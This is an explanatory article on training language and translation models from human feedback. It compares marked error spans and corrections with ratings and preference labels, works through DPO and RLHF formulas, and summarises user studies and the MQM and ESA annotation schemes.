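# Learning from corrections and marked error spans in the training of generation models

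## Background: how text generators are trained and what feedback people can give

Text-generating models make mistakes that their readers can often see. Someone checking a machine translation may mark the one wrong word, and the editor of an automatic summary may rewrite a sentence that misreports the source. Learning from corrections and marked error spans means training a model on the words these people marked or the text they rewrote. The more common method records only which of two outputs a person liked better. Much of the evidence on these more detailed kinds of feedback comes from machine translation, where the idea of having people repair the machine's output dates from the early 1950s. Researchers have since tried such feedback on summaries, answers to questions, image descriptions and drafts from writing assistants.

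### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text generated so far. The software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

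Suppose a model answers a question about Paris with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899 and stands in Paris". If the year splits into two pieces, and leaving out the full stop, that makes 12 tokens:

The · Eiffel · Tower · was · completed · in · 18 · 99 · and · stands · in · Paris

The builders finished in 1889, so exactly one token is wrong, the eighth.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. With x for the prompt, y for the output and y_<t for the output tokens before position t, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, gives what amounts to this formula:

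p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_<2) × … × p(y_T | x, y_<T)

If each of the 12 tokens had probability 0.9, the sentence would have probability 0.9¹², or about 0.28. If one of those tokens had probability 0.01 instead, the sentence's probability would drop to about 0.003. In practice, developers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per token.

Each factor depends on everything to its left, so replacing "99" with "89" can change every later factor as well as its own. The words "and stands in Paris" stay the same, but the model now computes their four probabilities after a different beginning.

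### Three ways to change the probabilities

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of web text, adjusting its parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers use feedback from people after this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use human feedback. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues training the model with the next-token loss used in pretraining, the sum of −log p(y_t | x, y_<t) over the tokens of the answer. The sum usually excludes the prompt's tokens. If the eighth token of the target answer is "89" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss; at 0.8 it would add 0.22. In its basic form, the method needs text worth imitating and cannot use bad outputs.

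Reinforcement learning from a reward model can use bad outputs too. Annotators compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score r that agrees with their choices. The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that people prefer output A to output B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points about 95%. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. It maximises the average of

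r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

where p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy. It is there because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it saw in training, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

In the standard set-up, the reward is a single number for the whole output. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes this reward as assigned to the final token. A low score for the Eiffel Tower sentence would thus be assigned to "Paris", four tokens after the mistake. The algorithm has to work out statistically, over many outputs, which tokens affected the score, a problem known as credit assignment.

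Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximises the objective above gives each output a probability proportional to p_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β). Solved for r, this gives β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. For a preference pair with preferred output y_w and rejected output y_l, it is

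L = −log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. Each step pushes up the log-probability of y_w and pushes down that of y_l, and the steps are larger for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two, and Lambert notes that DPO can reduce the probability of both texts, as long as the rejected one falls further. Every probability in the formula is a product over a whole text, so a preference label doesn't indicate which tokens made the difference.

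### What a person can supply

Annotators can respond to the Eiffel Tower sentence in at least five ways.

| Feedback | What the person supplies | On the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | One number for the whole output | 2 out of 5 |
| Preference | A choice between two outputs | Prefers "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" |
| Marking | The stretch of text that is wrong (or good) | Underlines "1899" |
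| Correction | The output, rewritten to remove its errors | Changes "1899" to "1889" |
| Text from scratch | A new answer, written without the output | "Gustave Eiffel's company finished its Paris tower in 1889" |

Ratings and preferences are both scalar feedback, meaning that one number or one comparison covers the whole output. A marking adds the location of an error and often a reason. Wu and colleagues store each marking as an error category with the positions of its first and last token, so the underlined year would become "incorrect fact, 7 to 8". Because people mark whole words but models generate tokens, the correct token "18" is marked as an error along with "99".

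Markings can also be positive. In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018) envisaged online shoppers highlighting the correct parts of a translated sentence. They argued that shoppers seldom know the source language but know their own well enough to see where a sentence goes wrong, sometimes with the help of a product photo. In their view, this does not qualify shoppers to grade the whole translation, and rewriting it takes effort and expertise. Marking falls between these two tasks, and Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), who ran the first user study of learning from error markings in *Correct Me If You Can*, also place it between corrections and scores for whole outputs.

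A person writing a correction, which translators call a post-edit, starts from the model's text and keeps whatever is acceptable. One measure of how much the text changed is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The faulty sentence and its correction differ by a single token. The answer written from scratch shares the facts but little of the wording, so comparing it with the model's sentence would show very little about where the model went wrong.

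Who wrote the text also matters. Text is on-policy if the model in training produced it, and off-policy if it came from another model or from a person. In reinforcement learning, text is strictly on-policy only if the current version of the model produced it, so samples become off-policy as soon as the parameters change. Lambert explains that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely and count text from the checkpoint at which preference training began. In some preference data, both the preferred and the rejected answers are off-policy. For Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the developers took preferred answers from a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

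People can rate or mark any text, but ratings and markings apply most naturally to the model's own output. A text that an annotator writes from scratch is entirely off-policy, while a corrected text is only partly so. In the corrected Eiffel Tower sentence, the model chose 11 of the 12 tokens and the annotator chose one, but the four tokens after the correction now follow a beginning that differs from the one the model wrote.

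### From post-editors to preference labels

Bar-Hillel (1953), in *Machine Translation*, thought that accurate translation without human help was out of the question in the near future and proposed partnerships between people and machines instead. Bar-Hillel found "machine plus post-editor" the most interesting of these in theory and perhaps the most useful in practice. The machine would be little more than a dictionary, listing English equivalents for each German word in columns. A subject expert, such as a chemist who could not read the original, would then choose a combination that made sense. Bar-Hillel's sample sentence, which was of average complexity, had some 50,000 possible combinations, not counting the prepositions. The expert's work produced one good translation but did not change the dictionary.

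The idea that a machine could learn from translators' corrections came later. Green, Heer and Manning, in *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI*, trace it to a 1980 memo by Martin Kay, who wanted a word processor for translators that would record their work and improve with use. The memo circulated little and was not published until 1998. By the time Green and colleagues wrote, translation systems could update themselves from a translator's post-edits within seconds, whereas conventional batch retraining took hours.

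Interactive-predictive translation, which the TransType project introduced in the 1990s, lets a person correct a translation while the system is still producing it. The user corrects the leftmost wrong word, and the system treats everything up to that point as correct and writes a new ending. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the user types 1889 and the system replaces the correct phrase "and stands in Paris", possibly with something worse. In *Segment-Based Interactive-Predictive Machine Translation*, Domingo, Peris and Casacuberta (2017) let the user first approve every correct stretch, wherever it appears, and delete surplus words between approved stretches. After each typed correction, the system fills only the gaps. Benjamin Marie and Aurélien Max had already built a touch-based interface for selecting correct parts in 2015.

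These two projects used the selections to improve the translation at hand, while Petrushkov and colleagues used them to train the model. All three simulated the markings instead of collecting them from people. They compared the machine's output with a reference, a translation that a person had produced independently. Petrushkov and colleagues tried two rules. One accepts any output word that occurs somewhere in the reference, and the other accepts only the longest run of words that the two texts share. If the reference is "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889 and is in Paris", the looser rule correctly rejects "1899" but also rejects "completed" and "stands", which are good words. The stricter rule accepts only "The Eiffel Tower was". Simulated markings are easy to produce and contain no human slips, but they penalise legitimate differences in wording. They also require a reference translation,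 and someone who has one could train on it directly.

Meanwhile, preference labels were becoming the standard for general-purpose language models. Lambert traces this mainly to work from 2017 in which people compared short clips of software agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied the same idea to language models in 2019 and then to summarisation. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning, and others copied this sequence. OpenAI says it used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Convenience also helped preference labels spread. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. DPO later removed much of the engineering that had made preference training hard for smaller groups.

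Preference training is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The preference labels often no longer come from people. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods, a strong language model chooses the preferred output. Each label is still a single judgment about a pair of outputs. In 2023, Wu and colleagues revived the older practice for large language models by asking annotators to mark irrelevant or false spans in long answers and to rewrite the answers as well.

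## What a correction or a marking tells a model that a preference label does not

In training, ratings, preferences, markings and corrections can all take the form of weights on tokens. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the training algorithm adjusts the model to increase

w_1 log p(y_1 | x) + w_2 log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + w_T log p(y_T | x, y_<T)

where w_t is the weight on token t. A positive weight makes a token more likely after the words that precede it, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero drops it from the sum. Kreutzer and colleagues write their training on corrections and on markings in this form, and ratings and preferences fit it too.

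| Feedback | Text in the sum | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 2, where the average is 3 | The model's sentence | −1 on all 12 tokens |
| Preference for "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" | Both sentences | +0.05 on the 6 preferred tokens, −0.05 on the 12 rejected ones |
| Marking of "1899" | The model's sentence | −0.5 on "18" and "99", +0.5 on the other ten |
| Correction to "1889" | The corrected sentence | +1 on all 12 tokens |

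The rating is negative because reinforcement-learning algorithms usually subtract an average score first. The preference weights are from the first step of DPO with β = 0.1. They shrink as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, but at each step they are equal in size for every token of both texts. The marking weights are those that worked best for Kreutzer and colleagues.

The rating makes all twelve tokens less likely, including "Tower" after "The Eiffel", though only one token is wrong. The preference pair is slightly more precise. Both sentences begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the updates for those three tokens cancel exactly. The other nine tokens of the rejected sentence all become less likely, though only "99" is wrong. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object to this uniform treatment because a single false token can reverse a preference, while filler words rarely matter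 to the person judging. The marking limits the penalty to two tokens, one of which is wrong.

The correction gives no token a negative weight, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the probability of "99" must fall if that of "89" rises enough. The tokens in the correction have equal weights but different effects, because the push on a token's score inside the model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If "89" has a probability of 0.2 and "Tower" has one of 0.99, the push on "89" is 80 times as strong. Training on a correction therefore concentrates on the words to which the model gave a low probability, which often include the ones the editor changed.

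### Finding the wrong token from scores alone

The longer a text is, the harder it is to work out from a single score how much each token contributed. Suppose the score is a sum of small contributions, one per token, which vary independently and by similar amounts. For any one token, the contributions of all the others are noise. In a 12-token sentence that noise is √11, or about 3.3, times the size of a typical contribution, and in a 400-token answer it is about 20 times. Averaging over n outputs divides the noise by √n, so reducing it to the size of one contribution takes 11 outputs for the sentence and 399 for the answer. Real tokens depend on one another, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the number of outputs needed does tend to rise with length.

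Averaging works because outputs differ. If the model answers the Eiffel Tower question many times, "Eiffel" will appear in both good and bad answers, so its rewards and penalties will roughly cancel. "1899" will appear only in answers with the wrong date, so its penalties will add up. But if every answer contains "1899", there is no correct answer to compare them with. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this problem in group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average for its group. When all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every weight is zero and learning stalls. Even then, a person could mark "1899" as an error in any one of the answers.

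There is some direct evidence that preference training identifies which words in a text are wrong. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors, raising the salary from 38k to 250k and changing an entry-level position to a management one. For each token they computed β log (p / p_ref), its share of the reward in the DPO formula. The values stood out at the planted errors and changed little for the other tokens, even though the training data contained no markings. They inspected only a few examples by eye and call for a larger study.

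More comparisons cannot fully determine where an error is. One reward might deduct a point for writing "99" after "18", and another might deduct it for whatever comes immediately after "1899". Every finished text has the same total under both, so comparing finished texts cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity does limited harm, because two rewards related in this way have the same optimal model, according to a 1999 proof that Rafailov and colleagues rely on. Still, where DPO locates an error is partly a matter of convention.

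The token-level values a model learns from preference labels also take time to settle. Earlier researchers found that DPO's per-token values overweight punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the early part of training. In a run of their own method, the fifth of tokens with the largest weights early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top fifth at the end.

### The price in data

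Theorists disagree less than their main results suggest about how much whole-output labels slow learning. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) calculates a worst case in which the score of one text gives no information about any other. With A possible tokens at each of H positions, an algorithm that has only whole-output scores may then need A^H attempts, because it must try every possible text. With ten options at each of 12 positions, that is a trillion attempts. Token-level rewards reduce the exponent from H to ξ + 1, where ξ is small if the model already tends to choose well. If ξ = 1, the same example takes a hundred attempts.

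Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, let the algorithm generalise between texts. Their procedure fits a score for every step so that the sums match the known totals as closely as possible, then treats the fitted scores as if annotators had supplied them. With n outputs of H steps each, the error from using fitted scores is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

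If C stays fixed, doubling the length of the outputs requires eight times as many of them to keep the same bound. That is a large increase, but the growth is far slower than exponential, and a similar result holds for preferences. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step-by-step labels probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms rather than a basic shortage of information.

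The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the improved model's behaviour. C measures this as the largest ratio between how often that model takes a given step in a given situation and how often the step occurs in the data. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, which helps to keep C small. In text generation, the situation is everything written so far, so the data cover a step near the end of a long answer only if they contain almost the whole answer, and few datasets will. The theorem still holds for text, but its guarantee is much weaker.

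*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for reasoning in n steps, learning from outcome labels takes roughly n / ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels. It also reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for chains of 20 steps, which matches the formula. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, because n / ln n grows more slowly than n. The advantage of step labels applies to chains without redundant steps. Where nobody can verify that a chain has no redundant steps, the paper treats the two kinds of label as equally efficient.

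Finer labels have worked better in mathematics experiments. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on identical sets of solutions, and those trained with step labels did best at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. A larger reward model, rather than human annotators, supplied the step labels. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested even denser feedback. The researchers first improved a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the improved model to grade every token that the original one wrote. Trained on these grades, the original model caught up in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had needed 70. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of dense feedback, because the grader had already learned the behaviour that reinforcement learning had to discover.

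### Estimating the weights without annotators

Developers who have only whole-output labels can try to work out the token weights automatically, and researchers proposed many ways to do this in 2025 and 2026. One method, which *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) summarises, runs the reward model on the text up to each token and credits that token with the change in score. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the score should drop at "99". Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, train a separate model to predict the final reward from an unfinished text. Putting privileged information in that model's prompt makes its token-level estimates more accurate and speeds up learning.

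*S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses a small network to divide each sentence's reward among its tokens. The shares are non-negative and add up to one, so the method can concentrate a bad sentence's penalty on certain words but cannot reward the good words in it. A human marking can penalize the bad words and reward the good ones in the same sentence.

Zhao and colleagues use DPO's own per-token values to weight tokens. Tokens with large values get more weight, especially where the frozen reference model was confident, and the average weight in each text stays at one. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the win rate over DPO's on two tests of chat answers, from 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard. On a third, MT-Bench, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. A reward model had ranked the training answers and nobody had marked errors in them, so the experiment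 does not show whether the method gave more weight to the words a careful reader would have marked.

### Counting bits

The number of possible responses limits how much information an annotator can supply. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, and a five-point rating at most 2.3. Marking errors in a 12-token output can carry up to 12 bits, one per token, or 11 if annotators mark whole words. Replacing one of those tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, allows about 600,000 different corrections and so carries up to 19 bits. A complete rewrite of the same length could carry 187. Thinking Machines make the same point about length, noting that reinforcement learning supplies a fixed number of bits per output, while grades on every token supply more bits as the output gets longer.

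In practice, annotators supply much less information than these limits, partly because predictable annotations carry little. If annotators mark 5% of tokens, and the marks are independent, 12 tokens yield 3.4 bits on average. Mistakes reduce the information further. A preference label that is wrong one time in five carries at most 0.28 bits. Many of the bits in a rewrite also reflect the editor's taste in words, which may be unrelated to quality.

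Comparisons can convey more than demonstrations when people make many errors. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people teaching a robot to cross a grid of coloured squares, either by demonstrating a complete route or by choosing between two routes. The researchers controlled how often the simulated people made errors. Demonstrations were more informative when people were careful, but comparisons were more informative when people were very erratic, even though the level of noise was the same for both tasks. Ghosal and colleagues explain that an erratic person with many options will often pick one that reveals nothing, whereas a well-designed comparison offers only two options, both of them informative. A person rewriting a text also has many options, although the study did not test text.

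Kreutzer and colleagues tested how much the locations of marks and corrections help in training a translation model. They fine-tuned an English–German model on about 1,000 marked or corrected sentences from TED talks. Then they replaced the detailed feedback with the share of words that the annotator had marked or changed, giving every token in a sentence the same weight. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100.

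| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9 |
| Markings | 24.6 |
| Markings reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 |
| Corrections | 24.6 |
| Corrections reduced to one score per sentence | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 24.1 |

Reducing the markings to a single score per sentence lost almost nothing. Human markings did beat random ones, but the random procedure was a weak baseline because it marked half of all words, far more than people did. The texts were also single sentences, and by the averaging argument the penalty for texts that short should be only modest. The scores also came from annotators who had just checked every word, and they probably score more accurately than annotators who have only glanced at the sentence.

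A larger experiment more clearly favoured training on error locations. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations in which professionals had marked the errors. They compared training on the marked spans with DPO on preference pairs formed from each translation's total error score. On two automatic quality metrics, training on spans was significantly better for English–German and at least as good as the best alternative for Chinese–English.

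### What each kind of feedback leaves out

A marking shows where an error is but not how to fix it. When training lowers the probability of "99", the probabilities of the other tokens rise, and those that were already likely gain most. If "87" was the second most likely token, the model may switch to 1887, the year construction began. Annotators also need text to underline, so they cannot mark an omission. One translation in Kreutzer and colleagues' study, for example, dropped "ordinarily" from "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife". The annotators could not mark faulty word order either, and asked for a way to show both.

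Even a correct mark may not fall on the cause of the error. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic. The right answer is zero because the cubes melt. A stronger model graded each token and gave the heaviest penalties to those that began the misleading phrases. The final answer, though wrong, received no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier text, but a person asked to mark the error might well underline it.

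A correction shows one of many possible ways to fix an output. For example, a machine translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald", where "dicker" is the wrong word for a dense forest. The editor replaced it with a form of "dicht", but also changed "Es war", which was fine, to the wordier "Es handelte sich um". Training gives the necessary change and the optional one the same weight. Comparing the two versions also yields a marking and a preference pair, but neither shows how much the text improved.

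Preference comparisons similarly omit the strength of a preference and the reasons for it, according to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that learning from comparisons favours models with high median performance over those with high average performance. Ratings do express degree, and some researchers have combined ratings with comparisons by letting annotators indicate the strength of a preference with a slider.

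### Faults that sit in no single span

"The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" contains no errors to mark, but it is useless as an answer to a question about when the tower was finished. An empty answer would have no marks either. Marking errors can also miss problems with tone and structure, because every sentence can be acceptable while the whole is too curt or badly ordered. Someone comparing two complete answers can take these problems into account.

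In Wu and colleagues' work on long answers, annotators marked irrelevant passages and false statements as spans, but judged missing information for the answer as a whole. The researchers trained the completeness reward model on comparisons, and when they left it out of training, answers became shorter and less complete. Their system, which they present as a case for fine-grained feedback, still relied on judgements of the whole answer for one of its three reward models.

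The comparisons worked because annotators judged only completeness. The completeness model agreed with the human judgement in 70.9% of pairs. A reward model trained on overall preferences agreed in 57.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Both models learned from whole outputs, so locating errors cannot explain the difference. Asking annotators a narrower question may have helped as much as marking spans did.

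The gain in overall quality was also modest. Annotators preferred the final answers of the system with fine-grained rewards in 30.5% of comparisons and those of the system with preference rewards in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. On 200 questions that is 61 wins to 49, a margin that chance could easily produce. The preference-trained system had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the same kind of judgement.

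*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides a sharper counterexample, using about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict these ratings directly. Others first predicted detailed attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or whether its objects matched the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better, and it was also cheaper if each attribute label costs as much to collect as an overall rating. The attribute labels came from AI models rather than people, and they described aspects of quality rather than locations. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues constructed the overall score from known attributes, and the detailed feedback did help. Detailed labels can therefore fail when they omit something that people care about.

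Very fine-grained rewards can also make training unstable. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (2024) reports that rewards on single tokens fluctuate widely, while a single reward for a whole step can cover both good and bad tokens. Its method therefore groups neighbouring tokens with similar rewards into segments, so the unit of feedback is closer to the phrase a person would underline.

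## What marking and correcting cost, and how reliable they are

Marking errors is much faster than correcting them, but annotators agree less about how much is wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues measured both speed and agreement in a 2020 user study of ten native German speakers with advanced English. Eight were students of translation or interpreting and two of computational linguistics, and each was paid €100. Each participant worked on 300 sentences that a model had translated from English TED talks, correcting 100, marking 100, and choosing between the two tasks for the last 100. After each task, participants also repeated the same 15 additional sentences, to test whether they agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. They saw one sentence at a time, in the original order, and could not use dictionaries.

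Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. The researchers estimated the difference at 42 seconds after controlling for participant, talk and sentence length. Correcting also took 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. Their conclusion that marking needed "several orders of magnitude" less effort overstates these results. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may have made marking a little faster, but it could hardly explain a fivefold difference.

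| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Sentences left untouched | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answers | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Share of sentences when free to choose | 61.9% | 38.1% |

The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha. It compares D_o, the disagreement between judgements of the same sentence, with D_e, the disagreement between judgements drawn at random:

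α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. Kreutzer and colleagues applied it to the share of words each person had marked or changed, ignoring which words those were. Two people who marked opposite halves of a sentence would therefore count as agreeing perfectly.

The low alpha for marking may also exaggerate the disagreement. For numerical judgements, alpha is usually calculated from squared differences. Suppose two annotators typically differ by 10 percentage points on the same sentence. If judgements drawn at random differ by 20 points, alpha is 1 − 100/400, or 0.75. If the random judgements differ by only 11 points, alpha is 1 − 100/121, or 0.17. Participants marked fewer than half as many words as they changed, so the shares of words marked probably lay closer together than the shares changed, which would lower alpha.

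When they had the choice, participants marked more often than they corrected, but 60% said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking would have earned them more per hour. The most common policy was to correct a sentence if words were missing or out of order, and to mark it if a word was wrong, which saved them from having to find the right one. They applied their policies inconsistently. On the repeated sentences, agreement on which task to choose was −0.008, no better than chance.

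### Training on a thousand sentences

Kreutzer and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent translation network on this feedback. The network, an older design than today's language models use, had already been trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs. Markings and corrections each raised its BLEU score by 0.7 points. Corrections were significantly better than markings on only one of three metrics, METEOR, which counts paraphrases as well as exact matches.

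Corrections take five times as long to collect as markings, so comparing equal numbers of sentences favours corrections. The researchers therefore also trained on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort to collect as the full set of markings. This raised BLEU by only 0.2, no more than random markings did, though on METEOR the small set of corrections matched the full set of markings. The researchers estimate that marking becomes the better use of annotators' time after about five and a half hours of total work.

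Three bilingual raters also compared 120 translations from each fine-tuned model with those of the original model. Excluding identical translations, they judged the model trained on markings better in 43.0% of cases and worse in 36.4%, and the model trained on corrections better in 49.1% and worse in 34.7%. Kreutzer and colleagues emphasise the share of translations that were at least as good as before. By that measure the two models look almost equal, at 64% for markings and 65.2% for corrections. But the gap between better and worse judgments was about 7 points for markings and 14 for corrections, although with so few sentences that difference could be due to chance.

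One score per sentence worked almost as well as detailed feedback, which weakens the case for collecting the detail. The scores taken from the markings were shares between 0 and 1, so training on them never penalised any word. The model trained on its own translations of TED sentences, weighted by these scores. Such training may help a model adapt to a new type of text even if nobody has checked the translations. The researchers did not test equal weights for all sentences, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from human judgement.

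The overall gain was too small for the experiment to reveal modest differences between methods. Another translator wrote the references independently, so a model that learns an editor's equally good wording does not score higher for it. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that this hid some of the benefit of corrections. Their result is good evidence that a thousand markings can improve a weak model about as much as a thousand corrections, but weak evidence that the location of errors doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues, who had about thirty times as many marked translations in each language pair, found that using the location did help.

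### Unnecessary edits and surviving errors

People asked to correct a text tend to over-edit, changing things that were already acceptable. Participants in the 2020 study left only three sentences unchanged when correcting, although when marking, they found no errors in about a quarter of the sentences. Some of the extra edits fixed real errors that participants had no way to mark, such as missing words or faulty word order. But Kreutzer and colleagues also found edits to translations that were already accurate and fluent, such as one that made the opening of the "thick forest" sentence wordier.

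People correcting machine output don't always over-edit it. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters correcting German–English translations in a specialised field changed only 37 of 150 machine-translated segments (a segment is usually a sentence or short paragraph). How much people edit depends on the quality of the draft and on the setting. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct Italian or Dutch translations of the same English texts, with or without possible errors highlighted. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed 5% of the text and the Dutch translators 14%. Highlights more than doubled the Italian rate but lowered the Dutch one by about a third. Whether a segment was left unchanged also depended heavily on the individual translator.

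Editors also miss errors. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) sorts the decisions of language-technology experts and translators by whether the machine's text was right and whether the editor changed it. From its counts, the experts left 19% of the machine's errors unchanged and the translators left 37%. The experts made 32% of their changes, and the translators 25%, to text that was already correct. Most of these changes were harmless, but the experts introduced 33 new errors and the translators 26.

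Editors miss some errors because the sentence reads well. A TED speaker mentioned a program called cadnano, the model wrote "Caboano", and the editor fixed other parts of the sentence but kept the wrong name. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the telephone game, in which each player passes on the previous player's mistake. A model trained on the corrected sentence will learn "Caboano" as the right answer. Editors also missed errors because they had no recording of the talks. When a speaker said "I am a nomadic artist", they could not tell that German required the feminine form.

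Sarti and colleagues tested attention to such errors by planting 13 serious ones, for example by deleting the "no" from "no significant differences". Translators who saw highlights fixed 16–20% more of them than those who did not. Most of the translators still said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

### MQM and Error Span Annotation

Professional annotators usually mark errors under a more detailed scheme than the one in the 2020 study. MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, came out of European research projects in the 2010s, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for research on machine translation. A translator reads the segment in its document, highlights each error, and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A formula then adds up the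 weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

Suppose a translation gives the Eiffel Tower's completion date as 1899, a major error (5 points), and also contains an awkward phrase (1 point) and a harmless punctuation slip (0.1 points). Its score is 6.1, where zero is perfect. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings of translation systems with the ability to tell those systems apart. This weight is sensible for comparing systems but may not be the best one for training them.

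Raters mark at most five errors per segment and choose the worst if there are more, so some errors in a poor translation go unmarked. Even trained professionals differ in strictness. Six raters scored English–German translations and another six scored Chinese–English ones, with similar workloads within each group. The raters' average scores fell within roughly 20% of the group mean for English–German and roughly 30% for Chinese–English. The strictest Chinese–English rater gave an average score of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50. Scores differed partly because raters used the error categories differently. One English–German rater, for example, hardly ever marked awkward style.

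*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter protocol, usually called ESA. Annotators label each error only as major or minor, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In tests on English–German translations, ESA took a median of 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. It also worked with bilingual speakers and ordinary translators, who earned half the hourly wage of the MQM specialists.

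To check that annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the random words in 76% of cases and ESA annotators in 56%. But the ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases. Many annotators must have noticed the damage without marking it, so even an obvious error can be missing from the marks.

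### Errors with no words to underline

Annotation schemes now handle missing text in several ways. ESA has a special tag for it. For *SiniticMTError*, a dataset of marked translations into Mandarin, Cantonese and other Chinese languages, Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to type the missing words into an editing box and then mark them. The resulting correction shows both where text is missing and what belongs there.

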